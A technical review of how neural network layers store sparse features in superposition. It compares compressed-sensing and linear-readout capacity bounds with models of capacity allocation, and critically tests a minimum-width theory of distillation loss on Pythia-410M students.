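Two equally important features should share the dimension if p is below 50%. If the second is a tenth as important as the first, they should share it only if p is below about 9%.

Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. Their toy model stores h = Wf and reconstructs the features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a list of adjustable constants. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability p that each feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. Each network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. On a plot of importance against sparsity, the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. They don't exactly match the boundaries given by the formula for on-off features, because active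 values in the toy model are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The map also depends on details of the model. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the version without b exactly and found a fourth outcome. When both features are frequent and important, the network can store their sum and read each feature as half of it. Redwood Research, which replicated the experiments, reported that the map looks quite different with other activation functions.

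In larger toy networks, importance and sparsity interact in the same way. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented each of the five most important features in its own dimension and did not represent the rest. As the features became sparser, it began to represent them in overlapping directions, first the less important features and eventually the most important ones.

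Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, these networks kept two features per dimension, in pairs with opposite directions. Sparser features formed denser arrangements, such as pentagons (five features in two dimensions) and square antiprisms (eight in three). The team suspects that these shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so the number kept, k, is m times a factor that depends on sparsity.

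### An estimate from compressed sensing

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a short list of weighted sums, suggests what that factor might be. If a = pF features are active at once, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose them from F is roughly a ln(F/a). Each dimension, read with limited precision, can convey only a fixed amount of information, so the required width should be proportional to a ln(F/a). Theorems about random directions confirm this.

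Elhage and colleagues substituted a = pF, which makes the width proportional to F · p ln(1/p), and left the constant open. Sarkar and Deka set the constant to 1, so that the number of features per dimension is

F/m = 1 / (p ln(1/p)).

The predicted loss floors depend on this formula. In layer 12 of Pythia-410M, an average of 218.3 of 28,665 latents are active at once, so p is 0.76%. The formula then gives 27 features per dimension, so fitting all the latents would take a width of 1,065, slightly more than the layer's actual width of 1,024.

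The formula fails for dense features. If every feature is always active, each needs its own dimension, so the formula should give 1 feature per dimension. Sarkar and Deka say the result is 1, but the formula gives infinity because ln(1) is zero. It never gives fewer than e (about 2.7) features per dimension, a minimum it reaches at p = 37%, and it gives more than 10 at p = 90%.

The formula mistakenly counts only which features are active and leaves no room for their values. If *a* active features can take any values, a linear code needs at least *a* dimensions to tell those values apart, so *F*/*m* cannot exceed 1/*p*. The formula exceeds this limit whenever *p* is above 37%. In language models *p* is far below that, so the constant matters more than this error.

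The estimate also depends on how one measures a, the number of active latents. For layer 8, Sarkar and Deka report about 7,400 active latents in their text, for which the formula gives a width of about 10,600, but only 235 in their table, for which it gives 1,147. In autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active, the experimenter chooses a and so largely determines the estimated capacity.

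### The constant in recovery theorems

The standard decoder in compressed sensing, ℓ1 minimisation, selects the feature list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation vector. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) explains why, for random directions, this decoder has a threshold width above which it recovers the list and below which it fails, both with high probability.

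For very sparse features the threshold is approximately

m = 2a ln(F/m),

in the form that follows from *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009). The constant is 2, not 1. But the logarithm contains F/m, which is smaller than F/a, so the width does not quite double. For Pythia's numbers the equation gives about 1,340. It is exact only in the limit of extreme sparsity, and computing the threshold numerically gives about 1,420, a third more than Sarkar and Deka's figure. If the decoder knows that feature values are never negative, the threshold drops to about 1,220.

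A formula that is guaranteed to work at finite sizes requires more. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) proves that a width of

2a ln(F/a) + 5a/4 + 1

is enough to recover a given list with high probability. For Pythia that is 2,400, of which the first term contributes 2,130, twice the original estimate. This bound also behaves sensibly for dense features. At p = 1 it allows 0.8 features per dimension, close to the correct value of 1.

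These figures are for a typical input. A set of directions that works for every possible combination of active features needs a constant of about 2e instead of 2, according to *Average Case Recovery Analysis of Tomographic Compressive Sensing* (2012), which would put Pythia's width near 2,800. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* proves a much more conservative guarantee, which requires a width of 11.7a(1.5 + ln(F/a)), or about 16,300.

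According to all these results, Pythia's 1,024 dimensions are too few to recover 28,665 features exactly. The network could still have that many features, because predicting text doesn't require exact recovery. It may also have fewer, since some latents may be fragments of the same feature.

With generic directions and exact arithmetic, 2a dimensions, or 437, are enough to give every list of up to 218 active features its own activation vector, so the ℓ1 threshold is not a hard limit on storage. Two lists could share a vector only if some 2a of the directions were linearly dependent, which does not happen with generic directions. But finding the right list would take an impractically long search, and a tiny error in the vector could change the answer completely.

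### What a linear readout can recover

A neural network layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and applies a simple nonlinearity, rather than running ℓ1 minimisation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026) therefore asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature.

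Suppose that any two directions overlap by at most μ and that active features have values between −1 and 1. In the worst case, a active features all push a readout the same way and change it by aμ. To keep this error below ε, the overlaps have to be below ε/a. Random directions achieve that with a width of order

a² ln F / ε².

Garg and colleagues also proved that no linear map does much better, even if the readout directions differ from the feature directions. The necessary width is of order (a²/ln a) · ln(F/a), so it grows almost as fast as a², whereas the width for ℓ1 minimisation grows roughly in proportion to a. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each readout doesn't change this order of growth. The ReLU helped in the two-feature example because the error there was averaged over inputs. Garg and colleagues require the readout to work for every combination of features, and the overlapping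 code always fails when both features are on.

Their lower bound does not cover Pythia, because it assumes that a is small compared with F. One version requires a to be below √F, which is 169 here, while a is 218. A short calculation fills the gap for an error limit of 0.5. Let M be the F × F matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the amount that feature j adds to the readout of feature i. All readouts come from m numbers, so the rank of M is at most m. Scale each row so that its diagonal entry is 1. To keep errors below 0.5 for every combination of 218 features, the squares of the other entries in each row can add up to at most 0.25. A matrix's rank is at least the squared sum of its diagonal entries divided by the sum of all its squared entries, so

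m ≥ F² / (1.25F) = 0.8F.

For Pythia's 28,665 features, a linear readout that must always work needs at least about 22,900 dimensions. It can therefore save at most about a fifth of the width needed to give each feature its own dimension.

Interference is smaller on a typical input, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for a given set of active features and random directions, a width of

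(2a/ε²) · ln(2F/δ)

keeps all readout errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This grows in proportion to a, not a². For Pythia it still comes to about 27,200 with an error limit of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%.

| Decoder | Requirement | Width for Pythia-410M, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified | Sarkar and Deka's formula, with a constant of 1 | 1,065 |
| ℓ1 minimisation | Exact recovery of a typical input, numerical threshold | about 1,420 |
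| ℓ1 minimisation | Exact recovery of a typical input, proven sufficient | 2,400 |
| ℓ1 minimisation | Exact recovery of every input, proven sufficient | 16,300 |
| Linear readout | Errors below 0.5 on a typical input, proven sufficient | 27,200 |
| Linear readout | Errors below 0.5 on every input | 22,900 to 28,665 |

A linear readout would work poorly at Pythia's width of 1,024 dimensions. With random directions and 218 active features of value 1, the interference in each readout has a standard deviation of √(a/m), or 0.46. If a feature counted as active whenever its readout exceeded 0.5, about 4,000 inactive features would look active, compared with 218 truly active ones. A better arrangement of directions would barely help, because the average squared overlap of 28,665 directions in 1,024 dimensions has a lower limit, and random directions are within 4% of it.

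Real activations differ from this calculation because their values are very unequal, so interference hides weak features but not the strongest ones. Features that rarely occur together can also share directions with less interference than independent features.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder is close to a linear readout, so it may miss features that a more elaborate decoder could find. Vompa tested this on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active latents per token. Replacing the activations with an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction raised the language-model loss by 0.10 nats. The increase was 0.04 nats with an autoencoder that found the strongest latent, subtracted its contribution and repeated the search. But another iterative method, which adjusted all the latents together, raised the loss by 0.13 nats when run for 16 rounds, so repeated decoding doesn't by itself ensure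 an improvement over the ordinary autoencoder.

### Storing features and computing with them

"Capacity" can mean three different quantities. The largest is the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in the layer. A decoder can recover fewer features than that, because the interference from all the active features adds up. The third quantity is the number of new features the layer can compute from the old ones.

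Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that compute whether both features in a pair are on. If only a fixed number of features are ever on together, storing n of these answers takes a width of order log n. A network of fixed depth and numerical precision that can compute n answers in any requested order needs a width of at least order √(n log n). The number of features that a network of width m can compute therefore grows at most as m²/log m, far more slowly than the number it can store.

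If the unknown constant in this limit were about 1, a layer of width 1,024 could compute about 150,000 features, so the limit may not constrain Pythia. The limit also applies to networks flexible enough for a whole family of tasks, and a single task may need less width. Shi and colleagues caution that the limit carries over to distillation only if the model's task meets the same assumptions.

Small trained networks do not always handle as many features as theory allows. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, a network with 50 hidden units was trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like evidence of computing in superposition. A follow-up study found that the training targets had accidentally mixed the features, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.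 Trained on clean targets with squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. When a third study replaced the squared error with a higher power, which penalizes large errors more, the network spread its errors over all 100 features. Whether a network drops features or overlaps them therefore depends on the loss as well as on width and sparsity.

### Counting effective features

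Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features without choosing a cutoff for which latents count. They add up each latent's activation over a sample and divide by the total for all latents, which gives the latent a share qᵢ. The effective number of features is

exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ),

the same formula as the entropy-based rank, with shares of activation in place of shares of variance. They divide this number by the layer's width to measure superposition. In toy models, where the true features are known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct answer. In Pythia-70M it peaked in the early feed-forward layers and then declined.

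Bereska and colleagues interpret the effective number as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. This interpretation is doubtful because the formula ignores how many features are active at once. If 10,000 features have equal shares, the effective number is 10,000 whether 2 or 2,000 are active, although 2,000 active features need far more width.

The formula measures how evenly activation is spread over the features, so its result depends heavily on the importance exponent β. If the activation shares of 28,665 features fell as rank^−β, the effective number of features would be about 21,500 for β = 0.5, 1,390 for β = 1 and 5 for β = 2. Under Zipf's law (β = 1), the Pythia-410M layer with 28 latents per dimension would have only 1.4 effective features per dimension.

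## How limited capacity is divided among features

The tail sum assumes that a network uses its capacity for the most important features and leaves out the rest completely. This assumption can be checked against three mathematical models of how capacity would be divided to minimise the loss. In all three, more important features get more capacity, but the models differ in how abruptly the shares drop to zero and in how many more features a network covers when its capacity doubles.

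### Fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. If wᵢ is the vector for feature i, which can have any length, the fraction is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Cᵢ is 1 if the vector is perpendicular to all the others, and it shrinks as the overlaps grow. A feature that the network ignores has a zero vector and a share of 0. In the earlier example of three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, each arrow has an overlap of −1/2 with the other two, so its share is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3.

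The shares of all features add up to at most m, the width of the layer. Feature i's overlaps with all F features form a vector of F numbers, and Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between this vector and the i-th coordinate axis. The F overlap vectors all lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, because the feature vectors have only m dimensions. Cᵢ therefore cannot exceed the squared length of the projection onto that subspace of the unit vector along the i-th axis. Over all F axes, these squared lengths add up to the subspace's dimension. The three arrows reach the limit, since 3 × 2/3 = 2.

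When capacity is divided optimally, moving a small fraction of a dimension from one feature to another cannot lower the loss. Extra capacity must therefore lower the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that has only part of a dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small fraction of a dimension would lower the loss at a rate below λ, and it gets a whole dimension if the last small fraction still lowers the loss at a rate above λ.

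If each small increase in a feature's share of a dimension helps more than the last, giving one feature the whole dimension is always better than splitting it. Every share is then 0 or 1, so the cutoff is sharp and the layer keeps exactly m features. If each increase helps less than the last, partial shares can be better.

### When the cutoff is sharp

Scherlis and colleagues solved one case exactly. A network has to compute the weighted sum of squares Σ vᵢxᵢ² from many independent inputs xᵢ, each with mean 0 and variance 1, using only m units that square their input. Each xᵢ is a feature. The answer depends on the kurtosis K, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. If K is below 3, the m features with the largest vᵢ have a dimension each and the rest have nothing. If K is above 3, the share is

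Cᵢ = ((K − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (K − 3),

or 0 if this is negative, and 1 if it exceeds 1.

If a feature is active on a fraction p of inputs and its active values are spread evenly on both sides of zero, its kurtosis is K = 1.8/p. The cutoff is then sharp only if features are active on more than 60% of inputs. Features in language models seem to be far sparser, so they should have partial shares of capacity if the toy model is a good guide.

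Ignoring feature i raises the loss by (K − 1)vᵢ². If this increase is proportional to i^(−β), then vᵢ is proportional to i^(−β/2). Suppose β = 1.5, each feature is active on 1% of inputs, and the layer has 1,000 dimensions. By the formula, about 95 features each have their own dimension, and another 37,900 share the remaining 905 dimensions.

| Rank | Share of a dimension | Part of the feature's importance lost |
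|---|---|---|
| Up to 95 | 1 | 0% |
| 240 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 21% |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 61% |
| Beyond 38,000 | 0 | 100% |

Sparse features therefore lose little by sharing capacity, and the boundary between kept and dropped features extends over tens of thousands of ranks. The loss still falls as m^(−(β−1)), with the same exponent as the tail sum, because doubling the width doubles every rank in the table, provided the list of features is long enough.

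The smooth decline in shares is partly specific to this task. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which reconstructs its input, many features keep a share of about 1/2 over a wide range of importance because they form pairs with opposite directions. In both toy models, shares switch abruptly between 0 and 1 when features are dense.

### Neurons that different networks have in common

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied the idea of divided capacity to large trained networks. They ran pairs of language models on the same set of about 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of each feed-forward neuron in one model with those of every feed-forward neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's closest match. A neuron that mostly follows one feature should have a counterpart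 in another model, whereas a neuron that mixes many features probably mixes different ones in each model.

The models had between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons. The number of shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, and the range was the same for image models. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many shared ones. Untrained networks had few matches and no trend. Shuffling one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other's also removed the trend. The power-law fits had an R² of about 0.99, but each curve was fitted to only three to six model sizes. The DINOv3 family of image models showed no clear trend.

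To explain the exponents, Dravid and colleagues give each feature an isolation score sᵢ. This is the variance that the feature contributes to its most dedicated neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. They assume that importance falls as i^(−β) with β above 1, and that training maximises

Σ i^(−β) log(1 + sᵢ), with Σ sᵢ at most κN,

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm comes from information theory, where it describes how much a noisy measurement reduces uncertainty. The limit κN follows from assuming that the total variance of the activations is at most proportional to N.

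At the maximum, a small increase in sᵢ is worth the same for every feature with a positive score, so i^(−β)/(1 + sᵢ) is constant. If R is the rank at which the score reaches zero, this constant is R^(−β), and therefore

sᵢ = (R/i)^β − 1 for every rank i below R.

These scores have to add up to κN. Because β is above 1, the sum of i^(−β) approaches a constant, ζ(β), so for large networks

κN ≈ ζ(β)R^β, and R ≈ (κN/ζ(β))^(1/β).

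The number of features that score above any fixed threshold also grows as N^(1/β). If those features correspond to the shared neurons, exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply a β of about 1.4 to 2.0.

Dravid and colleagues assume the importance curve, so this is not a measurement of β. Their simulations build the predicted scores into artificial neurons, which tests the matching method but not whether training divides capacity this way. The implied range is also steeper than the 1.00 to 1.27 that Peter and Søgaard measured for latents in Gemma. Those measured values would make the number of shared neurons grow with an exponent of 0.79 to 1.

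The exponent 1/β also depends on the scores being able to grow without limit. With β = 1.5, the most important feature has 38% of the total score, however large the network is. A single neuron would then have at least 38% of the variance the model allows for the entire network. If the scores had a maximum, as the shares in Scherlis and colleagues' work do, R would grow in proportion to N, which contradicts the neuron counts.

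In this model, the network still represents features ranked below R, mixed together in the remaining neurons, so R does not show which features a narrower network would drop.

The evidence is better for the order in which features become isolated. In larger Pythia models, the strongest activations of shared neurons came increasingly from code and mathematics, which make up about 12% and 3% of the training text. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so differences in training data do not explain this shift.

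### One feature can absorb many units

A feature with several dimensions can keep improving as a network devotes more units to it. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, calculates how best to divide capacity in that case. Training data fall into clusters of very unequal size, and a network approximates a separate function on each cluster. With more units, it can divide a cluster more finely and approximate the function better. Michaud and colleagues (2025) apply the same mathematics to sparse autoencoders, with features in place of clusters and latents as the units.

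Suppose feature i has nᵢ units and its error falls as nᵢ^(−c). The total loss to minimise is

Σ i^(−β) nᵢ^(−c), with Σ nᵢ = N.

One more unit has to be worth the same for every feature, so i^(−β) nᵢ^(−(1+c)) is constant. Let R be the rank of the last feature with at least one unit. Then

nᵢ = (R/i)^γ, where γ = β/(1 + c),

and adding up the units gives

N = R^γ · (1 + 2^(−γ) + … + R^(−γ)).

If c is above β − 1, then γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets is roughly R^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). This makes N about R/(1 − γ), so the number of features covered grows in proportion to capacity. The loss falls as N^(−(β−1)), which matches the tail sum.

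If c is below β − 1, γ is above 1 and the sum in brackets approaches a constant. R therefore grows only as N^((1+c)/β), most new units go to features the network already covers, and the loss falls as N^(−c).

The logarithm in Dravid and colleagues' model behaves like the limit of this formula as c approaches 0, so their exponent is 1/β. If c were 0.5, the same neuron counts would imply a β of 2.1 to 3.0.

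Brill derives a value for β from percolation theory, which describes the clusters that form when neighbouring points are linked at random. For data with many dimensions, cluster sizes at the critical density of links follow a power law with β = 2, and each cluster has an effective dimension of 4. A ReLU network's error on such a cluster should fall with c of at least 1, which is at or above the boundary between the two regimes.

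To test the formula, Brill simulated clusters and fitted them with nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a value from the closest known example. Of 2,000 random ways to divide 500 units, the best were close to the division predicted by the formula. This supports the calculation of the optimum, but Brill did not test whether a neural network finds that optimum through training.

### 100 million latents, 3 million features

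The rule of equal benefit explains the earlier simulation, in which 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. The simulated features had β = 1.5, and all but the most frequent needed just one latent each. Covering the feature of rank R therefore lowers the loss by R^(−1.5), while adding one more latent to the n already on the first feature lowers it by about c · n^(−(1+c)). If c = 0.05, these reductions are equal when n is 97 million and R is 2.9 million. Features beyond that rank occur so rarely that covering one would lower the loss even less than the tiny reduction from adding another latent to the first feature.

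An exponent of 0.05 is realistic for some artificial features. Michaud and colleagues measured about that value for autoencoders trained on points from the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions. For the higher-dimensional spheres, adding latents kept reducing the loss up to at least 10,000 latents.

Real features may not cause this problem because they usually vary in strength. Points on a sphere are all equally far from its centre, so a feature with that shape has constant strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. An eight-dimensional feature would then take about 16 latents instead of millions. They think this is probably the best argument that real autoencoders avoid the problem, but they leave the question open.

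They also looked for signs of crowding in trained autoencoders. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional feature, many would have nearly identical directions. Few latents did in the autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. Some autoencoders had 10 to 100 latents with a near-duplicate, and in the one the team examined, all the near-duplicates were dead. Near-duplicates were more common in an autoencoder for an image model, but they could be redundant copies of the same latent.

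Later evidence suggests that real features take up more latents than they need. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week form curves or surfaces in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A small, fixed group of latents could represent each shape, but the autoencoders used a redundant mixture of latents, some of which responded only to part of a shape. This does not show that the number of latents per feature keeps rising as autoencoders grow.

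### What doubling the capacity does

The table shows what each model predicts if β = 1.5 and a network that covers 10,000 features doubles in capacity. In Dravid and colleagues' model, a feature is covered if its isolation score is positive.

| Model | Features covered after doubling | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scherlis and colleagues | 20,000 | falls to 71% |
| Dravid and colleagues | 15,900 | falls by about the same amount at every doubling |
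| Brill and Michaud and colleagues, c = 1 | about 20,000 | falls to 71% |
| The same, c = 0.05 | 16,200 | falls to 97% |

In the last row, halving the capacity again would remove 38% of the covered features but raise the loss by only about 3.5%. The number of features a narrower network drops can therefore be a poor guide to how much worse it performs. The tail sum would also be misleading here, because most of the loss comes from common features that the network represents imperfectly.

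The entry for Dravid and colleagues shows that their formula is unsuitable for predicting loss, because a loss that fell by a fixed amount at every doubling would eventually become negative. The formula is better read as a description of how cleanly neurons separate features.

The units of capacity also differ between the models. Scherlis and colleagues count dimensions, Dravid and colleagues count neurons, and Michaud and colleagues count latents. Brill counts independent degrees of freedom and leaves open how these relate to parameters. If the degrees of freedom are proportional to the parameter count, his β of 2 implies that loss falls with an exponent of 1, far faster than in real language models. If they are proportional to width, the predicted exponent is 0.387, close to the 0.34 and 0.35 that researchers estimated from the Chinchilla experiments on language-model scaling.

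### Whether training finds the best division

All three models describe an optimum, which gradient descent might not reach. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by mixing 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and it improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, its accuracy stayed near zero even after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

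Gu and colleagues argue that a small model lowers its loss more by using its capacity for web text, so it uses none for the biographies until they are common enough or the model is large enough. Lack of exposure can hardly explain this failure. Their theory also predicts that deleting some biographies at random should make a model memorise more of them in total, because each remaining one then appears more often, and experiments confirmed this.

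In this account, capacity goes first to the features that lower the loss most per unit of capacity. A moderately important feature that takes little capacity can therefore receive it before a more important one that takes a lot. The tail sum ignores this difference because it assumes every feature takes the same amount of capacity.

*A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law* (2024) reports that, as small trained networks grew wider, the ratios between the numbers of neurons used for different subtasks stayed constant. The formula of Brill and of Michaud and colleagues predicts the same for features that a network already covers, since the ratio of nᵢ to nⱼ is (j/i)^γ at any capacity. The 2024 paper also proposes that loss falls as 1/N, which matches the formula with c = 1 if the network already covers every subtask.

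Small models may also miss rare features because they forget them during training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) proposes that small models begin to learn rare tasks, but updates from frequent tasks undo this progress before the next rare example arrives. In one experiment, the researchers varied the spacing of a task's examples while keeping its average frequency fixed. Long gaps between batches of examples made the model worse at the task, while short gaps made almost no difference. If the best division of capacity depended only on average frequency, it would not change with the spacing. A small network might therefore have room for some of the rare features it lacks, and could learn them if training presented them more evenly.

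## Tests of the predicted loss on compressed language models

Sarkar and Deka used the tail sum to predict how much a student loses when it is distilled from a wider teacher. They tested the prediction on toy networks and on five students of Pythia-410M. Wider students had lower losses, as predicted, but a formula based only on the number of parameters fits the five losses equally well. Larger distillation experiments and studies of compressed weight matrices do not show whether dropped features cause the loss.

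### The minimum-width argument

The argument has three premises. The teacher's features are sparse, so a student layer of width m can hold k features, about 27 per dimension in Pythia-410M. The student gives its capacity to the most important features first and drops the rest completely. And the student's hidden layer is the main bottleneck, so nothing later in the network can recover what it drops. If all three hold, the distillation loss cannot fall below the tail sum

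I_(k+1) · E[f²_(k+1)] + … + I_F · E[f²_F],

where Iᵢ is the weight of feature i in the loss and E[fᵢ²] is its mean squared activation. Sarkar and Deka call this a minimum-width theorem, because the bound reaches zero only when the student is wide enough for all F features.

Sparsity is the best supported premise, since the average latent in Pythia-410M is active on less than 1% of tokens. But the formula for k applies this average to every latent, even though firing frequencies vary greatly.

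The sharp cutoff is harder to defend. Sarkar and Deka cite Scherlis and colleagues for it, but in the case that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, the cutoff is gradual for features this sparse. Sarkar and Deka estimate that using a sharp cutoff causes an error of 5–15% near the critical width, where all features just fit.

For the bottleneck, Sarkar and Deka rely on the data processing inequality, the information-theory result that later processing cannot restore information lost in an earlier step. This applies directly to the toy model, where the activation vector is the only route from input to output. But in a language model, every token has its own activation vector at each layer, and attention lets later layers read the vectors of earlier tokens. A feature missing from one vector may therefore be recoverable from the others, or the student may compute it in a later layer. Sarkar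 and Deka acknowledge that they have not proved the extension to many layers, and cite the good fit on Pythia as support.

The theorem's tail sum is in squared activation and the distillation loss is in nats, so any test on a language model also needs a fitted conversion factor. For Pythia, Iᵢ is already the mean squared activation, so applying the formula literally would count that quantity twice. Sarkar and Deka do not say whether they did this.

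### The toy test

The first test used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with the importance of feature i set to 1/i. Its 48 configurations combined 10, 20 or 40 features, four levels of sparsity from 80% to 99%, and teachers of width 3, 5, 8 or 10. For each configuration, Sarkar and Deka trained students of every width up to the teacher's, with 20 random seeds. Predicted and actual loss floors correlated at 0.93 across 140 points.

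These configurations contain 312 combinations of teacher and student, and the formula predicts zero loss for 172 of them. The correlation has 140 points, which equals the number of remaining combinations and suggests that it leaves out every prediction of zero. Some of those predictions must be wrong. By the formula, one dimension can hold 21 features at 99% sparsity, so a student of width 1 should have zero loss when there are only 10. But a single weighted sum is not enough to determine which of the 10 features is active and how strongly, so the real loss is above zero.

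By the same count, only four of the 140 points have 99% sparsity, the level at which Sarkar and Deka report the highest accuracy. The formula also does not include the teacher's width, so it gives only 43 different predictions for the 140 points.

The main text reports a "MAPE" (mean absolute percentage error) of 93.9%, which would mean that predictions are off by nearly the true value on average. The figure is probably a mislabeled accuracy, since the paper reports a median accuracy above 93% elsewhere. The paper does not define accuracy, and a prediction of zero for a very small loss could score well or badly depending on the definition.

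Sarkar and Deka also tested a version of the formula that allows only one feature per dimension. Its R² was −0.04, slightly worse than predicting the average loss every time. Consistently high predictions lower R² but not correlation, so comparing this R² with the other version's correlation does not show how much better the version with superposition is. Sarkar and Deka attribute the negative R² to the formula overestimating the floors, and describe its result as an upper bound. If that is also true of the version with superposition, it contradicts the theorem, which gives a lower bound.

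### Five students of Pythia-410M

For the language-model test, Sarkar and Deka trained students with widths from 128 to 1,024. All had the teacher's 24 layers and vocabulary, and the widest had the same architecture as the teacher. They trained each student to minimise the KL divergence between its predictions and the teacher's, after flattening both with a temperature of 2. The loss floor is the average evaluation loss over the last tenth of training.

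The table compares the observed floors with the tail sum measured at layer 12 and with what exact power laws would give for the same 28,665 latents. Relative values are fractions of the value at width 128.

| Width | Parameters | Measured tail sum, relative | Tail sum if β = 1 | Tail sum if β = 3.05 | Observed loss (nats per token) | Observed loss, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.320 | 1.000 |
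| 256 | 45M | 0.503 | 0.673 | 0.231 | 1.008 | 0.764 |
| 512 | 127M | 0.140 | 0.346 | 0.046 | 0.733 | 0.555 |
| 768 | 247M | 0.020 | 0.154 | 0.013 | 0.652 | 0.494 |
| 1,024 | 405M | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.586 | 0.444 |

Neither exponent fits the measured tail sum, as the steepening importance curve suggested. Matching the sum requires a β of about 1.7 at width 256, about 2.05 at width 512 and about 2.7 at width 768.

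The five losses are in the predicted order, but this is weak evidence because almost any theory predicts that larger students do better. The sizes of the differences are more informative. The tail sum falls a thousandfold from the narrowest student to the widest, while the observed loss falls by a little over half.

### The constant baseline

To account for this difference, Sarkar and Deka split the loss into a part proportional to the tail sum and a baseline that does not depend on width:

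loss = 8.97 × tail sum + 0.623.

The fit has an R² of 0.993 with a baseline and −1.98 without one. They argue that the baseline is more than a fitted constant because it can be measured independently using the full-width student, which gives 0.586 nats, within about 6% of the fitted value. With the baseline fixed at 0.586 and only the conversion factor fitted, R² is still about 0.98.

The remaining errors are concentrated where the theory predicts almost no change. Between widths 768 and 1,024, the fitted formula predicts a fall of 0.013 nats, but the loss fell by 0.066, five times as much. Sarkar and Deka's breakdown of the loss does not show this error because it counts everything above the baseline as geometric, whether or not the tail sum predicts it. At width 768, they attribute 10% of the loss to geometry, but the tail sum multiplied by 8.97 accounts for only 2%.

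They also fitted a power law to the same losses, with a much lower baseline:

loss = 11.6 × m^(−0.47) + 0.13.

This formula implies that about three quarters of the full-width student's loss depends on width, while the other implies that almost none of it does. They attribute the exponent 0.47 to the tail of the importance distribution, with β = 3.05. But for a long list of features, the loss exponent should be β − 1, or 2.05. An exponent of 0.47 would imply a β of 1.47.

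Five losses are too few to determine which formula is right, so the next table adds two simple alternatives, fitted to the same losses without any information about features. N is the total number of parameters in millions.

| Formula for the loss | Fitted constants | R² | Predicted loss at width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.97 × tail sum + 0.623 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 11.6 × m^(−0.47) + 0.13 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.45 |
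| 13.0 / √m + 0.18 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.47 |
| 2.76 × N^(−0.26) | 2 | 0.993 | 0.41 |

With two constants each, the square-root formula fits slightly better than the tail sum, and the power law in parameter count fits equally well without a baseline. The sparse autoencoder measurements therefore do not improve the fit. They could still help predict losses outside this range. A student wider than the teacher would be a good test, because the tail sum predicts no further improvement once all features fit, while the other three formulas predict a clearly lower loss.

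### Limited training and the full-width student

The full-width student's loss is 44% of the narrowest student's, although the theory predicts almost no loss. Sarkar and Deka argue that some loss is expected because even this student is slightly too narrow to fit all the latents. But they calculate that the missing features contribute about 0.001 nats, less than 0.2% of this student's loss.

The paper calls the rest an architectural baseline, which only a change in depth or training objective could lower. This explanation cannot be right for the full-width student, because it has the same architecture as the teacher and would have zero loss if it copied the teacher's weights. The 0.586 nats must therefore come from training rather than from a lack of capacity.

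Each student trained on only about 0.49 billion tokens (30,000 batches of 32 sequences with 512 tokens each). That is about 27 tokens per parameter for the narrowest student but only 1.2 for the widest, compared with a common rule of thumb of about 20 for training a language model efficiently. The wider students were probably much further from their true floors, which would make the observed benefit of width smaller than the real one.

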